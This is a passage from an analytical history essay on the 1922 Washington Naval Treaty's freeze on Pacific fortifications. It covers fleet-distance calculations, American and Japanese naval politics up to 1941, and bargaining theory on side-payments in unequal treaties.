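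In February 1920 Admiral Robert Coontz, the head of the American navy, used almost the same threshold when he said that the United States needed a three-to-two superiority over Japan to make up for its inadequate Pacific bases. His figure is consistent with the 10 per cent rule, since a fleet that starts 50 per cent stronger and loses a third of its strength on the way arrives equal to its opponent. He also applied the ratio in reverse, and thought that an American fleet with only two-thirds of British strength could stop Britain from using its bases in the western Atlantic.

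The Japanese navy knew the American estimate. Sadao Asada, a historian who worked from Japanese naval records, writes in Goldstein and Maurer that the Japanese navy obtained a copy of a confidential American war plan in October 1920. From this and other intelligence, its staff concluded that the American navy wanted at least a three-to-two advantage before it would cross the Pacific. Because the two navies agreed on what an offensive required, any ratio that made an American offensive look feasible would make Japan's defence look inadequate, and no ratio could satisfy both.

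These rules were guesses that officers found useful, partly because they justified requests for ships. Nobody had fought a war across the Pacific, and the nearest precedent was Tsushima in 1905, when the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic. Japanese planners hoped to repeat that victory.

Ellis wrote that a fleet's power generally varies inversely with its distance from base. Taken literally, that would mean a much steeper loss than 10 per cent per 1,000 miles. According to the essay of April 1922, the American fleet, however large, would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii without a base in the Far East. Time later reported that the navy's rule of thumb for a safe operating radius was 2,500 miles. The National Interest's *Could The U.S. Navy's War Plan Orange (For Fighting Japan) Be Used Against China?* reports that American planners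 came to expect Japanese submarines and aircraft to contest the last 3,000 miles of the voyage.

### An illustrative calculation

The American rule makes it possible to express the freeze in ships. The calculation below is only illustrative, and estimates the difference a base at Guam would have made in a hypothetical battle near Yokohama.

Honolulu is about 3,400 nautical miles from Yokohama by sea and about 3,350 by the shortest line over the globe. Guam is about 1,350 miles from Yokohama, which fits the essay's figure of less than 1,400.

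Suppose a fleet loses 10 per cent of its remaining strength for every 1,000 miles it sails. An American fleet of strength 10 that sails 3,400 miles from Honolulu arrives with 10 × 0.9^3.4, or 6.99. If it sails 1,350 miles from Guam, it arrives with 10 × 0.9^1.35, or 8.67. The Japanese fleet fights at home and keeps its full strength of 6. To do as well against the fleet from Guam as it does against the fleet from Honolulu, Japan would need a strength of 6 × 8.67 ÷ 6.99, or about 7.4. Under this assumption, denying the Americans a base at Guam has the same effect as raising Japan's strength from 6 to about 7.4, which is more than the 7 it had asked for.

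The same assumptions show how much stronger than Japan's the American fleet would be on arrival:

| | No American base at Guam | Working American base at Guam |
|---|---|---|
| Japan has 60 per cent | 16 per cent stronger | 45 per cent stronger |
| Japan has 70 per cent | about equal | 24 per cent stronger |

Japan would be better off with 60 per cent of America's battleship tonnage and no American base at Guam than with 70 per cent and a working base there.

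The result depends heavily on the rate of loss. If a fleet loses only 5 per cent per 1,000 miles, Japan's 6 is worth about 6.7, and the freeze does not quite make up for the missing ten points. The break-even rate is about 7.2 per cent. Zimm notes that the rule did not specify whether to take each loss from the fleet's current strength, as above, or from its original strength, though officers seem to have favoured the original. If losses are taken from original strength, Japan's 6 is worth about 7.9 at a 10 per cent loss, and the break-even rate falls to about 6.4 per cent.

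The answer also depends on where the battle takes place. In a fight near Manila, a base at Guam would have saved the Americans about 3,300 miles instead of about 2,050, and denying it would make Japan's quota of 6 worth about 8.5. Japan's fleet would also lose some strength by steaming that far south, but the loss would be the same with or without an American base at Guam, so the comparison still holds.

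All these figures hold only if, without the freeze, the United States would certainly have had a working base at Guam when war came. That required Congress to pay for the base, the navy to finish it, and the garrison to hold it until the fleet arrived. If the chance of all this was one in four, the expected worth of Japan's 6 falls from 7.4 to about 6.4. It reaches 7 only if the chance was at least about 70 per cent, or a little over 50 per cent if one subtracts losses from the fleet's original strength. At a 5 per cent loss per 1,000 miles, it stays below 7 even if the base was certain.

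That test is demanding because it requires the freeze to have fully replaced ten points of tonnage. If Hughes was never going to grant 70 per cent, Japan's choice was between 60 per cent with a freeze and 60 per cent without one. The freeze was then worth having even if the base was unlikely to be built. It also ruled out the worst case in the table, an American fleet that arrived 45 per cent stronger, and a cautious government might value that protection at more than its average worth.

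### Would Congress have paid for a base?

Hughes expected Congress to refuse the money to fortify the Pacific bases, and the historian John Maurer, writing in The National Interest, thinks he was right. Maurer extends the point to Britain in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer. Neither government wanted the expense of strong forward positions in East Asia, so giving them up was a small concession for both.

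The record before the treaty supports Hughes. Congress had never given the navy enough money for a main base in the western Pacific, and other projects had priority over Guam. In July 1920 the Joint Board, a committee of senior army and navy officers, ranked the Pacific bases it wanted. A fleet base in Hawaii came first, then minor bases at Guam and at Cavite in Manila Bay, and then a full fleet base at Guam. The navy had also moved half its battleships to the Pacific in 1919, so it urgently needed larger yards on the west coast. Even according to the essay of April 1922, which argued for fortifying Guam, San Francisco and Hawaii did not yet have adequate facilities.

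The Senate's handling of the treaty suggests that few politicians cared much about the bases. Thomas Buckley, another contributor to Goldstein and Maurer, reports that neither the Senate Foreign Relations Committee nor the House naval committee held hearings on it, so naval officers had no chance to testify against it. The Senate debated the treaty for only a few days, and one senator voted no. Senators were voting on a popular treaty as a whole, so the vote does not show what they thought of Article XIX alone. But senators who planned to spend heavily on Guam would presumably have objected to a clause that prohibited it.

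There are reasons to put the chance above zero. The freeze would last until at least the end of 1936, and a crisis with Japan might have changed Congress's mind in that time. Congress had been willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on battleships, and the treaty freed some of that money. Buckley reports Braisted's suggestion that the savings went to aircraft carriers and naval aviation, so some might have gone to a base had the treaty allowed one. Guam could also have been useful before it had a full set of docks. Under the plan in the April 1922 essay, it would at first have only naval stores and defences that could withstand a battle fleet, and the Americans would add the rest early in a war.

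Even so, a working base at Guam by the mid-1930s looks unlikely even without the freeze. The House of Representatives refused to fund harbour works there in 1939, after the freeze had lapsed, which supports this view. If the chance of a base was around one in four, the 10 per cent rule implies that the freeze made up for somewhat less than half of the ten points Japan gave up.

Hughes's argument therefore weakens the case that the freeze fully compensated Japan. The less likely Congress was to build the base, the less the United States gave up and the less Japan received. Maurer argues both that the United States gave up little and that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific. If Congress would never have paid for a base, Japan already had much of that dominance in 1921, and the freeze added a legal guarantee that it would continue.

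Both sides could think they had done well if they disagreed about how likely the United States was to build the bases. Hughes, who knew Congress, had reason to doubt it would fund them. Japanese officers had seen an American plan for an offensive across the Pacific, which made much more sense with a base in the western Pacific. According to Asada, Kato Tomosaburo thought American bases at Guam and in the Philippines mattered more to Pacific strategy than haggling over the ratio. He could therefore value the promise highly even though the Americans thought they were giving up little.

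### The American naval objection

Braisted writes that American naval officers, who had expected to argue about ships, saw the base freeze in Article XIX as the treaty's "really stunning provision." Before the conference, the navy's General Board, which advised the Secretary of the Navy, had asked for a fleet twice the size of Japan's and had even wanted to acquire the French Pacific islands to open a southern route to the Philippines. The navy got less than its two-to-one ratio, though more than Coontz's three to two, and it lost the right to build the bases its plans depended on.

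The strongest version of the complaint appeared in the essay of April 1922. According to the essay, the United States had virtually disarmed in the Far East, which left Japan all-powerful there though weaker on paper, so the treaty had not established a ratio of 5 to 3 in the region.

Under the 10 per cent rule, this is an exaggeration, because the American fleet still reaches Yokohama about 16 per cent stronger than Japan's. But the essay used a different rule, under which a fleet is powerless more than 2,000 miles from its last base. An American fleet from Honolulu would then have no strength off Yokohama, while one from Guam would have its full strength. The outcome would depend entirely on the base, whether Japan had 60 or 70 per cent.

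Neither rule describes a real campaign well. A gradual loss understates what happens when a fleet runs out of fuel or cannot repair its ships. A fixed limit leaves out the fleet's ability to capture anchorages and move its supplies forward, which the planners intended to do in the Marshalls and Carolines. Japan could not lawfully fortify those islands under its League of Nations mandate, so the islands were a possible route for the Americans. The essay allowed for a return to the Far East after about three years. On this view, Japan had time to take the Philippines and prepare its defences before a larger fleet could reach it.

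The American fleet could also have got round the freeze by using Singapore, if Britain cooperated. In September 1922, American planners thought that their fleet could sail directly to the western Pacific if it could use a British base there. Singapore would have helped in the Philippines but much less off Japan. It is nearly 2,900 miles from Yokohama, so on the 10 per cent rule an American fleet based there would arrive off Japan with a strength of about 7.4, compared with 7.0 from Honolulu and 8.7 from Guam.

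Under the treaty, the United States gave up the option to build a secure base at Guam. The critics were right that such a base would have transformed the American position, but they wrote as if the United States already had one. By their own account, Japan could have captured Guam within two weeks in February 1922, and it could have done so a year earlier too. The option to secure the island was valuable only if Congress was likely to use it.

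### Kato Kanji's objection

Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, opposed the treaty. He insisted on 70 per cent throughout the conference, and when his chief, Kato Tomosaburo, overruled him, he secretly sent his objections to the naval staff in Tokyo. Asada writes that on the day Japan accepted 60 per cent, people saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting that as far as he was concerned war with America had begun. The freeze was already part of the settlement by then, so he evidently did not think it made up for the lost ten percentage points.

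The table above supports him if the starting point is 1921, when the Americans had no fleet base at Guam. By their own rule of thumb, a Japanese fleet at 70 per cent would have met them as an equal. At 60 per cent, with the freeze, it would meet an American fleet 16 per cent stronger than itself. The freeze kept the Americans at Hawaii, where they already were, and the case for 70 per cent had always assumed that they would have to come a long way. Compared with 1921, Japan had lost ten percentage points of tonnage and gained nothing. The freeze compensated Japan only if the Americans would otherwise have fortified Guam.

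Kato Kanji also worried about things that a base freeze could not change. He thought the United States could turn its industrial wealth into warships once a war began, while Japan would have to fight with what it already had. Japan therefore needed a large peacetime fleet and a decisive victory in the first few months of the war. On this reasoning, delaying the Americans by three years had a serious drawback. If they could not reach the western Pacific quickly, they might wait, build more ships and come later with overwhelming strength. Some Japanese officers raised this possibility in the following years, and saw that it would make their efforts to preserve the ratio useless.

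His remaining objection was about status, so no estimate of fuel, docks or distance could answer it. He believed that Japan, as a sovereign nation, was entitled to equality with the United States, and that accepting 70 per cent was already the most it could concede.

Kato Tomosaburo agreed with him about American industry but drew the opposite conclusion. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was not up to a building race with the United States, and he thought its security therefore depended on avoiding war with America. For him, the freeze had only to make 60 per cent safe enough to accept, even if it did not restore ten points of fighting strength.

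## What the parties did between 1922 and 1941

The freeze helped Japan only as long as the other powers observed it and a fleet without forward bases remained weak off Japan. The United States and Britain largely kept to Article XIX. But within months of signing, American naval planners were designing a substitute for the prohibited bases, and the Japanese officers who had opposed the ratio never accepted the freeze as compensation for it. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which ended both the ratio and the freeze.

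### Compliance in the frozen islands

According to Braisted's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, the Joint Board of senior American army and navy officers decided in May 1922 that the United States should strictly observe Article XIX's limits on fortifications and naval facilities ashore. It also decided that the article did not restrict mobile forces. On this reading, the United States could send any number of troops and ships to the Philippines, though the board thought it unwise to send more at the time.

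The navy's plans were similar. Its readiness plan of February 1923 gave Pacific bases the highest priority among shore works, but provided only for maintenance at Guam and Manila Bay. The governor-general of the Philippines and the admiral commanding the small Asiatic Fleet wanted every effort made to hold the islands for the main fleet. The Joint Board named Manila, Panama and Hawaii as the three most important coastal positions to defend, but the United States did not build a fleet base at Manila.

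Manila's position then deteriorated. Army and navy exercises in 1925 and 1926 showed that long-range guns could destroy naval facilities even inside the area the garrison planned to hold longest. By 1928 army officers in the islands expected the forts at the mouth of Manila Bay to last no more than 90 days, and the Joint Board assumed that the fleet could not use the bay as its base. Article XIX held the defences near their 1922 level but did not limit the guns and aircraft that might attack them, so in this respect the freeze became more valuable to Japan over time.

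It is hard to tell how much of this restraint was due to the treaty. In 1936 Admiral William Standley, the head of the navy, told a meeting recorded by Pell that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years and failed to fortify them. He presumably meant that the islands as a whole had no serious defences, since there were forts in Manila Bay. No treaty had prohibited fortification for the first 24 of those years.

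In 1923, British politicians argued over whether the treaty allowed a larger dock at Hong Kong. Article XIX barred larger naval repair facilities but not commercial harbour works, and it had no rule for classifying a dock that a private company owned and a navy used.

Private docks were already important to the Royal Navy. In Hansard (1926), the record of British parliamentary debates, the navy minister lists docks in British Pacific territory large enough for the cruisers then under construction. Two were at Hong Kong, and both belonged to commercial companies older than the treaty. Britain could therefore repair a new cruiser inside the frozen area without enlarging its naval yard. Battleships needed much larger docks, so these two did not make Hong Kong a base for the main fleet.

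Britain planned to put that base at Singapore, which was just outside the frozen area, so Japan could not complain of a breach. The cabinet had approved the project in June 1921, before the Washington Conference met, so the freeze did not cause it. The National Archives' catalogue entry *Singapore floating dock* describes a file from the summer of 1926 on allocating the contract for the dock to the Hong Kong and Whampoa Dock Company, which owned one of the two Hong Kong docks on the minister's list. Work on the base was slow, partly because a Labour government suspended it in 1924, and the main dry dock opened only in 1938. The promise Japan obtained kept Britain's main eastern base roughly 1,300 miles further from Yokohama than Hong Kong was, but Britain had already chosen the more distant site.

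Historians disagree most about Japan's conduct in the Marianas, Carolines and Marshalls, where the League mandate and a separate convention with the United States prohibited bases. Wartime and early post-war accounts often claimed that Japan had secretly fortified these islands for many years. Later historians, including Mark Peattie, found little evidence of this before the late 1930s. The airfields and harbour works of the mid-1930s also had civilian uses, and in their view Japan began building clearly military bases only around 1939. Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer about the naval treaty as a whole, notes that it had no verification procedures and places most of the major violations in the 1930s.

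The dates matter because American planners counted on unfortified anchorages in these islands along the route to the Philippines. If Japan was arming the islands by the mid-1930s, it was closing that route while the United States still observed the freeze at Guam. If the later date is right, both countries broadly kept their promises about bases until the naval treaty expired, and cheating on bases does not explain why the bargain ended.

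### American substitutes for bases

A floating dry dock is a large hollow vessel that its crew floods until a ship can enter, then pumps out to lift the ship clear of the water. A navy can tow it to any sheltered harbour. Long before the treaty, American officers had considered building a whole base around one. *Movable base* (1904), an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, called the floating dock the essential part of any temporary base. It proposed a group of units that could work together or separate to serve ships nearer the fighting.

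Article XIX made the idea more urgent. According to Braisted, naval planners concluded in September 1922 that the fleet would have to bring its base with it, and that one dock for the largest warships would take 18 months to build. A secret appendix to the readiness plan, adopted in December 1923, described equipment for two such bases. The larger would probably go to the Philippines and the smaller to a harbour closer to Japan. The navy could prepare this at home without breaching Article XIX, and it could suspend the article once war began.

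Japan had wanted the American fleet to arrive in the western Pacific weakened by its voyage, but the treaty only prohibited permanent works in certain places. The United States could make the prohibition less useful to Japan by building ships with longer range and sending supplies and repair facilities with them. The American rule was that a fleet lost 10 per cent of its strength per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet from Honolulu would reach Yokohama about 16 per cent stronger than a Japanese fleet built to the 60 per cent ratio. If better supply and repair cut the loss to 7 per cent, it would arrive about 30 per cent stronger. The lower rate is an assumption, but it shows how Japan could lose much of its protection even if the United States built nothing the treaty prohibited.

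The US Navy practised crossing the Pacific. It was replacing coal with oil, which made long voyages easier to supply. It devised a cruising formation in which rings of submarines, destroyers, cruisers and battleships surrounded the supply ships and, if one was available, the mobile base. In 1925 Admiral Coontz took 56 vessels, including 12 battleships, from Hawaii to Australia and New Zealand, a voyage about as long as the one from Pearl Harbor to Manila. He said the cruise showed that the fleet could maintain itself far from its home bases. But the fleet had sailed to friendly ports in peacetime, when no enemy was attacking its tankers.

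The navy lacked the equipment its plans required. In January 1924 its war planners listed what was missing for the relief of the Philippines: floating docks for the heaviest ships, 40 cruisers, 48 submarines, five ships for distilling fresh water, and more than half the men needed. Theodore Roosevelt Jr, the assistant secretary of the navy, feared that once Japan took the islands, the American public would demand that the fleet sail at once, without a dock. He wrote to the General Board about this in July, but in September the board declined to put a dock ahead of warships. The board's opinion carried weight because it had been the navy's senior advisory body since its creation in 1900 (Price, 1989). The head of the navy conceded the same year that Congress was unlikely to fund the planned level of readiness for some years.

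In 1928 American planners wanted to seize Amami-Oshima as a base for blockading Japan, but would not risk their heavy ships there until the navy had built a large floating dock and moved it to the Philippines. They expected this to delay the attack until about 450 days after mobilisation. Article XIX barred Japan from fortifying the island, so the freeze also limited Japan's defences at a place where the Americans hoped to land. The navy did not get floating docks that could lift a battleship at a forward base until the Second World War, after the freeze had expired.

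Aircraft carriers arrived much sooner. The treaty let the United States finish two incomplete battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and in a 1932 exercise their aircraft attacked Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies. Carriers could replace some of what an air base at Guam would have provided, though they could not repair a damaged battleship. Article XIX was only one reason for this development. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull's argument that the limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on carriers and submarines.

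The historian John Kuehn goes further and argues that the treaty strengthened the American navy. Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's *Agents of Innovation*, a book on the General Board and fleet design, is convinced that the treaty made the navy stronger by 1941 even though it halted battleship construction. This is plausible for carriers and for the design of long-range ships. The argument fits the floating docks less well, because the General Board itself refused to give them priority in 1924. The navy had also lacked money for a western Pacific base before 1922, so it would probably have needed a mobile one even without Article XIX.

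Japan looked for substitutes too. From 1923 it planned to use large, fast submarines to attack the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and it later gave heavy cruisers a similar role. The treaty did not limit the numbers of either. Japan was trying to increase the strength the American fleet lost with distance while the United States worked to reduce that loss, and nobody could know before a war which side would be more successful.

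Japanese officers nevertheless thought that distance was protecting Japan less. Asada describes a naval staff study from late 1929 on the new heavy cruisers, which carried 8-inch guns and could sail very far without refuelling. The study warned that these ships could link previously isolated American outposts, from the Aleutians and Hawaii to Samoa, Guam and the Philippines. It concluded that the Pacific had almost become an American lake and that Japan was rapidly losing its geographical advantage.

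The naval staff used this conclusion to support its demand for 70 per cent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage. Japan had accepted a lower battleship ratio in return for the freeze, and its officers now wanted a higher cruiser ratio partly because distance no longer gave Japan the same security. The study is not neutral evidence, since the staff had wanted 70 per cent for many years and was looking for arguments. But it shows how compensation can lose value even when nobody breaks the agreement, and how the recipient may then ask for more of what it gave up.

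### The Treaty and Fleet factions in Japan

Historians call the Japanese officers who supported naval limitation the Treaty Faction and their opponents the Fleet Faction, though both groups were informal. The Treaty Faction held many important posts in the Navy Ministry, while the Fleet Faction was strongest on the naval staff and in the fleet. The dispute was partly about who should decide the navy's size. Ministry officials thought the government had to weigh money and diplomacy against military needs, but staff officers regarded their estimate of those needs as binding.

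Kato Tomosaburo became prime minister in June 1922 and remained navy minister for almost another year. He hoped to open the ministry to civilian ministers and put the naval staff firmly under its control, but he died in August 1923 without achieving either. According to Asada, the army and navy staffs had agreed a new national defence policy that February, with the reluctant consent of Kato, who was dying. The policy named the United States as Japan's main potential enemy and predicted an eventual clash over American economic policy in China and discrimination against Japanese immigrants. Asada finds it ironic that Japan adopted this policy just when the naval treaty had made a transpacific offensive impracticable for either side. The freeze gave Japan much of the security Kato wanted but did not change the naval staff's view of the United States.

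Japan's sacrifices under the treaty were also easier to see than its benefits. The Japanese navy scrapped ships and dismissed personnel, and its academy admitted fewer than one-fifth as many cadets in 1922 as the year before. The benefit was the continued absence of an American base that had never existed. In 1925, however, Japanese officers saw Coontz's fleet cross the Pacific, and Kato Kanji and his subordinates took the cruise as a rehearsal for an attack on Japan.

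Kato Kanji tried to make up for the lower ratio by training harder. After he took command of the Combined Fleet in December 1926, he ordered relentless night exercises. In August 1927, a double collision during one of these exercises involved four cruisers and caused 120 casualties. Afterwards he told his commanders that they needed still more of this training, which the navy had been devoted to since accepting the ratio. Officers could therefore blame the ratio for the hardships and dangers of their daily work, but they did not experience the freeze's benefits as directly.

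In September 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo concluded that the treaty was, on the whole, to Japan's advantage, because it kept much richer countries from outbuilding Japan in battleships. According to Asada, the committee wrote that Japan had accepted 60 per cent in capital ships only in return for the freeze on Pacific fortifications. It argued that Japan had therefore never abandoned its claim to 70 per cent and was free to demand that ratio in other classes of ship.

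The committee's report is some of the best later evidence that the Japanese navy understood the freeze as compensation. The committee had a motive to say so, because it was preparing Japan's case for the next conference and needed to explain why the Washington ratio should not apply to cruisers. But the report was strictly confidential and most of the committee's members supported the treaty, so they probably believed what they wrote. They also thought the freeze compensated Japan only for its battleship ratio, so the United States would have to offer something else if it wanted Japan to accept 60 per cent in cruisers.

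At the London Naval Conference of 1930, Japan wanted 70 per cent of the combined American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. The compromise gave it almost 70 per cent overall. Its formal heavy cruiser quota was 60 per cent of the American one, but the United States promised not to complete three of its own heavy cruisers during the treaty's life, which kept Japan's actual ratio slightly above 70 per cent until 1936. Japan also received equality in submarines, but at 52,700 tons, about a third less than it had wanted.

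Japan did better in these percentages than it had at Washington, but the opposition was far more intense. Kato Kanji, now chief of the naval staff, compared the offer to a pie crust with no filling. He told the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that a shortage of submarines would hinder the capture of the Philippines and weaken attacks on the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. Hamaguchi accepted the treaty anyway. That November an attacker shot him, and he later died of his wounds. The Supreme Military Council had told the emperor in July that the navy opposed continuing the London treaty after 1936.

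Buckley reports that in 1930 some American senators suggested the delegates should have threatened to revoke the clause freezing fortifications if Japan insisted on more than 60 per cent of the smaller ships. The Hoover administration was unwilling to risk the conference by doing so. The senators treated the freeze as compensation for Japan's acceptance of the ratio generally, whereas the Nomura committee thought it compensated Japan only for the capital-ship ratio.

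Japan's seizure of Manchuria, which began in 1931, worsened relations with the United States. The Fleet Faction gained control of the Japanese navy, and Osumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933 to 1936, forced leading supporters of naval limitation into early retirement. On 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, the Japanese government gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty, whose obligations would all expire at the end of 1936.

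By giving notice, Japan chose to lose the freeze to escape the ratio. Its leaders may no longer have thought the freeze was adequate compensation. They may also have guessed that they could keep its benefits without accepting the ratio, since the Americans had shown little interest in building the bases. The officers who now controlled naval policy had opposed the original bargain. Kato Tomosaburo had accepted the compensation for Japan, but his rivals did not value it after he died.

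### The attempt to save Article XIX in 1936

Japan left the second London naval conference early in 1936, and Britain then proposed to renew Article XIX as a separate treaty. Sir Robert Craigie, a British official, had raised the idea with Norman Davis, an American negotiator, that winter. Craigie said that if the freeze lapsed, the British government would face strong pressure to fortify Hong Kong, which would give Japan a pretext to fortify Formosa. This suggests that Article XIX had restrained Britain more than it had the United States, whose officers had no plans to fortify the Philippines.

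Davis replied that the freeze had been one link in a chain and that Japan had broken the chain in several places. He saw no sense in keeping this link alone just after Japan had refused a naval agreement. When American officials met later that year to prepare a formal answer, Pell recorded Davis's complaint that Britain had changed its reasons. In February Britain had wanted the renewal to help it resist pressure to strengthen Hong Kong. Now it wanted an amendment allowing it to modernise existing fortifications, apparently so that it could strengthen Hong Kong.

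The Americans refused to renew the base freeze, although they expected to keep to it anyway. Standley told the meeting that the United States was certainly not going to fortify Manila. General Stanley Embick said the army considered the Philippines indefensible and thought the island fortress of Corregidor was useful only as a refuge where the flag could keep flying. Renewal would have required the Americans to give up little, so they must have had other reasons to refuse.

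Dooman and Davis cared more about what the United States would receive in return. Dooman argued that the freeze had been an American concession within a larger settlement, and that the United States should not grant it again without compensation. He also wanted to avoid a long commitment while power in East Asia was changing quickly. Davis feared that talks on bases would lead to a non-aggression pact that restricted the United States and Britain but left Japan free to deal with the Soviet Union. He recalled that the United States had given up its superiority in the Pacific in 1922 in return for a promise of political stability, and that extreme instability had followed.

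Japan still wanted the freeze even after it had rejected the ratio and American planners had spent fourteen years looking for substitutes for fortified bases. Dooman inferred from this interest that fortifications remained important to Japan, and Standley suspected that Japan was trying to arrange a new trade. The United States let the freeze expire on schedule at the end of 1936.

### The House vote on Guam

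The United States was now free to fortify Guam, and in December 1938 a navy board recommended a major base there. The Roosevelt administration asked Congress for a much smaller project, about $5 million of harbour improvements. In February 1939 the House of Representatives removed the money from a naval bill. By then the freeze had been over for more than two years, and Japan was fighting a large war in China.

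The vote supports Hughes's belief that Congress would not have paid for a base in the 1920s. Congress had also been reluctant to pay for ships that the treaty allowed, so it probably would not have paid for docks and forts at Guam. Buckley points out that three administrations chose not to build the navy up to its treaty limits. They kept its budget near $350 million a year when he thinks the country could have afforded at least $100 million more.

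But the House in 1939 faced a different question from the one Congress would have faced in 1922. The United States had since promised independence to the Philippines, which weakened the case for a base on the route there. Opponents also worried that building at Guam would provoke Japan, and the freeze may have added to that fear. After the United States had left the island alone for fourteen years under a treaty, even modest harbour works could look like a hostile change of policy. If so, the vote was partly an effect of Article XIX and is poor evidence of what Congress would have done without the article.

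Whether Congress would have fortified Guam without the freeze also depends on what would have replaced the bargain. If Japan had accepted 60 per cent anyway, Congress would very likely have refused to fortify the island in a period of naval reductions and low spending. If Japan had rejected the ratio and the building race had continued, Congress might have seen a Pacific base as part of that race. The 1939 vote is better evidence of what Congress would have done in the first case than in the second, which Japan had more reason to fear.

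Congress later paid for some of the work at Guam that it had earlier refused to fund, and contractors began construction there in 1941. The work started too late to provide a secure base before Japan captured the island on 10 December that year.

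## What bargaining theory and other unequal treaties show

In December 1921, Kato proposed what political scientists call issue linkage, in which governments settle several matters together so that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Research on issue linkage helps explain why the base freeze appealed to both sides and why Japan later gave it up along with the ratio. Four later agreements offset unequal limits with uncounted weapons, nuclear technology, security promises and money.

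### How a second issue can rescue a bargain

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known linkages of their day looked like attempts by a country to use a strong position on one issue to win on another. They added a more cooperative reason for linkage, taken from the economics of exchange. Two governments that value the issues differently can trade concessions across them and so reach agreements that they could not reach one issue at a time.

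Negotiators need a zone of possible agreement, a range of terms that every party prefers to no deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) showed that adding an issue can create or widen this zone, but can also shrink or destroy it. At Washington, the base freeze probably widened the zone, but it might have made agreement impossible for Hughes if Kato had insisted on including Hawaii.

Linking issues also takes time and effort. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that early studies of linkage stressed the extra work of negotiating several issues together. The Washington delegates faced this extra work in their long dispute over "Japan proper".

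It can be hard to tell compensation from a threat. President Nixon persuaded Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. He was threatening to withhold Okinawa if Japan could otherwise have counted on getting it back, and offering compensation if not. The value of the freeze similarly depends on whether the United States would have fortified Guam without it.

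### Four conditions for a side-payment

Suppose a limit leaves the weaker state 10 worse off in security and the stronger state 12 better off. In return, the stronger state offers a concession that leaves it 6 worse off and the weaker state 14 better off. If both keep their word, the weaker state gains 4 overall and the stronger state gains 6.

This bargain is easy because the receiver values the concession much more than the giver does. Cash would be harder to use because it is worth about the same to both states. The stronger state would pay at most 12, and even that would leave the weaker state only 2 ahead.

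The weaker state also has to consider whether the concession will last. If it loses 10 from the limit either way, and gains 14 only if the concession lasts, its expected gain is 14p − 10, where p is the chance that the concession lasts. It should refuse if it thinks that chance is below 10/14, or about 71 per cent. If the stronger state promised 12 in cash instead, the weaker state would have to be at least 83 per cent sure of getting it before accepting.

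*Side Payments in World Politics* (2025), an article by Ethan Kapstein of Princeton University, is about such doubts. No authority above states enforces their promises, so they discount each other's offers. According to Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, a summary of the article, Kapstein found that both sides are more likely to keep to a side-payment that requires little money or political sacrifice. He also thinks the two states must want different things from the agreement.

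Compensation must also offset the particular harm that the limit causes. Money can replace lost trade, but it may not protect a state from a neighbour that has become relatively stronger. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes a relative-gains problem in which a state rejects a profitable deal because it fears that the other side will later use its larger gains against it. He treats this as a commitment problem, since the stronger state cannot bind itself not to exploit its advantage. Limiting how the stronger state can use that advantage, for example by banning forward bases, therefore addresses the weaker state's fear more directly than a payment.

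A side-payment is safer for the receiver if the giver cannot withdraw it without serious loss once the receiver has complied. The 71 per cent threshold holds only if the weaker state can never undo its sacrifice. If it could recover 6 of the 10 after the concession failed, it would lose only 4, and should accept a concession it thought had more than a 50 per cent chance of lasting. Brazil had this kind of protection when the United States agreed to pay it $147 million a year for the right to continue subsidies to American cotton that Brazil had disputed. The World Trade Organization had already given Brazil permission to retaliate, and Brazil could do so if the payments stopped.

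Kapstein recommends treating side-payments as a flow, because a state may need a continuing reason to stay in an agreement. Fearon's model of treaty enforcement helps to show why. Two states share a yearly benefit from cooperating, but each can gain by cheating until the other detects it, after which cooperation ends for good. A state has reason to keep its word only if

r × D ≤ ln[(a + c) ÷ (a − s)].

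Here r is the state's discount rate, D is the time the other state takes to detect cheating, a is the yearly gain from cheating, c is the yearly cost of having no agreement, and s is the state's share of the yearly benefit. A smaller share lowers the right-hand side, so a state with a poor deal is more tempted to cheat.

Suppose the total yearly benefit is 1, the gain from cheating 1.5, the cost of having no agreement 0.5 and the discount rate 10 per cent. If the states share the benefit equally, the agreement can survive detection delays of up to 6.9 years. If they divide it 5:3, the limit for the weaker state falls to about 5.8 years. A side-payment of 0.25 a year that stops when the other side detects cheating brings the limit back to 6.9 years, because the weaker state has more to lose. A single payment at the start leaves the limit at 5.8 years, because the weaker state keeps the money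 whether or not it complies.

The formula also suggests another reason Japan kept to an unequal treaty for so long. A state that would suffer badly without an agreement has a high c and will tolerate a smaller share. Kato Tomosaburo feared a building race, so Japan might have kept to its 60 per cent quota for some years even without the base freeze.

A side-payment can also bring agreement sooner. Fearon argues that states have more reason to hold out for good terms when they expect a treaty to last, because the winner will enjoy those terms for longer. In one of his examples, two states have a 63 per cent chance of settling within a year in the slowest outcome the model allows, which implies an average delay of one year. If compensation halved the difference between the better and the worse deal, the average delay under his formula would be just under six months.

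Finally, leaders must be able to defend the exchange at home. Governments often find it easier to trade concessions in kind than to pay each other money. They also have a motive to exaggerate their difficulties, because a state that claims a larger loss can ask for more compensation. Kato may have exaggerated his difficulties in his talks with Hughes.

### SALT I: fewer launchers and more warheads

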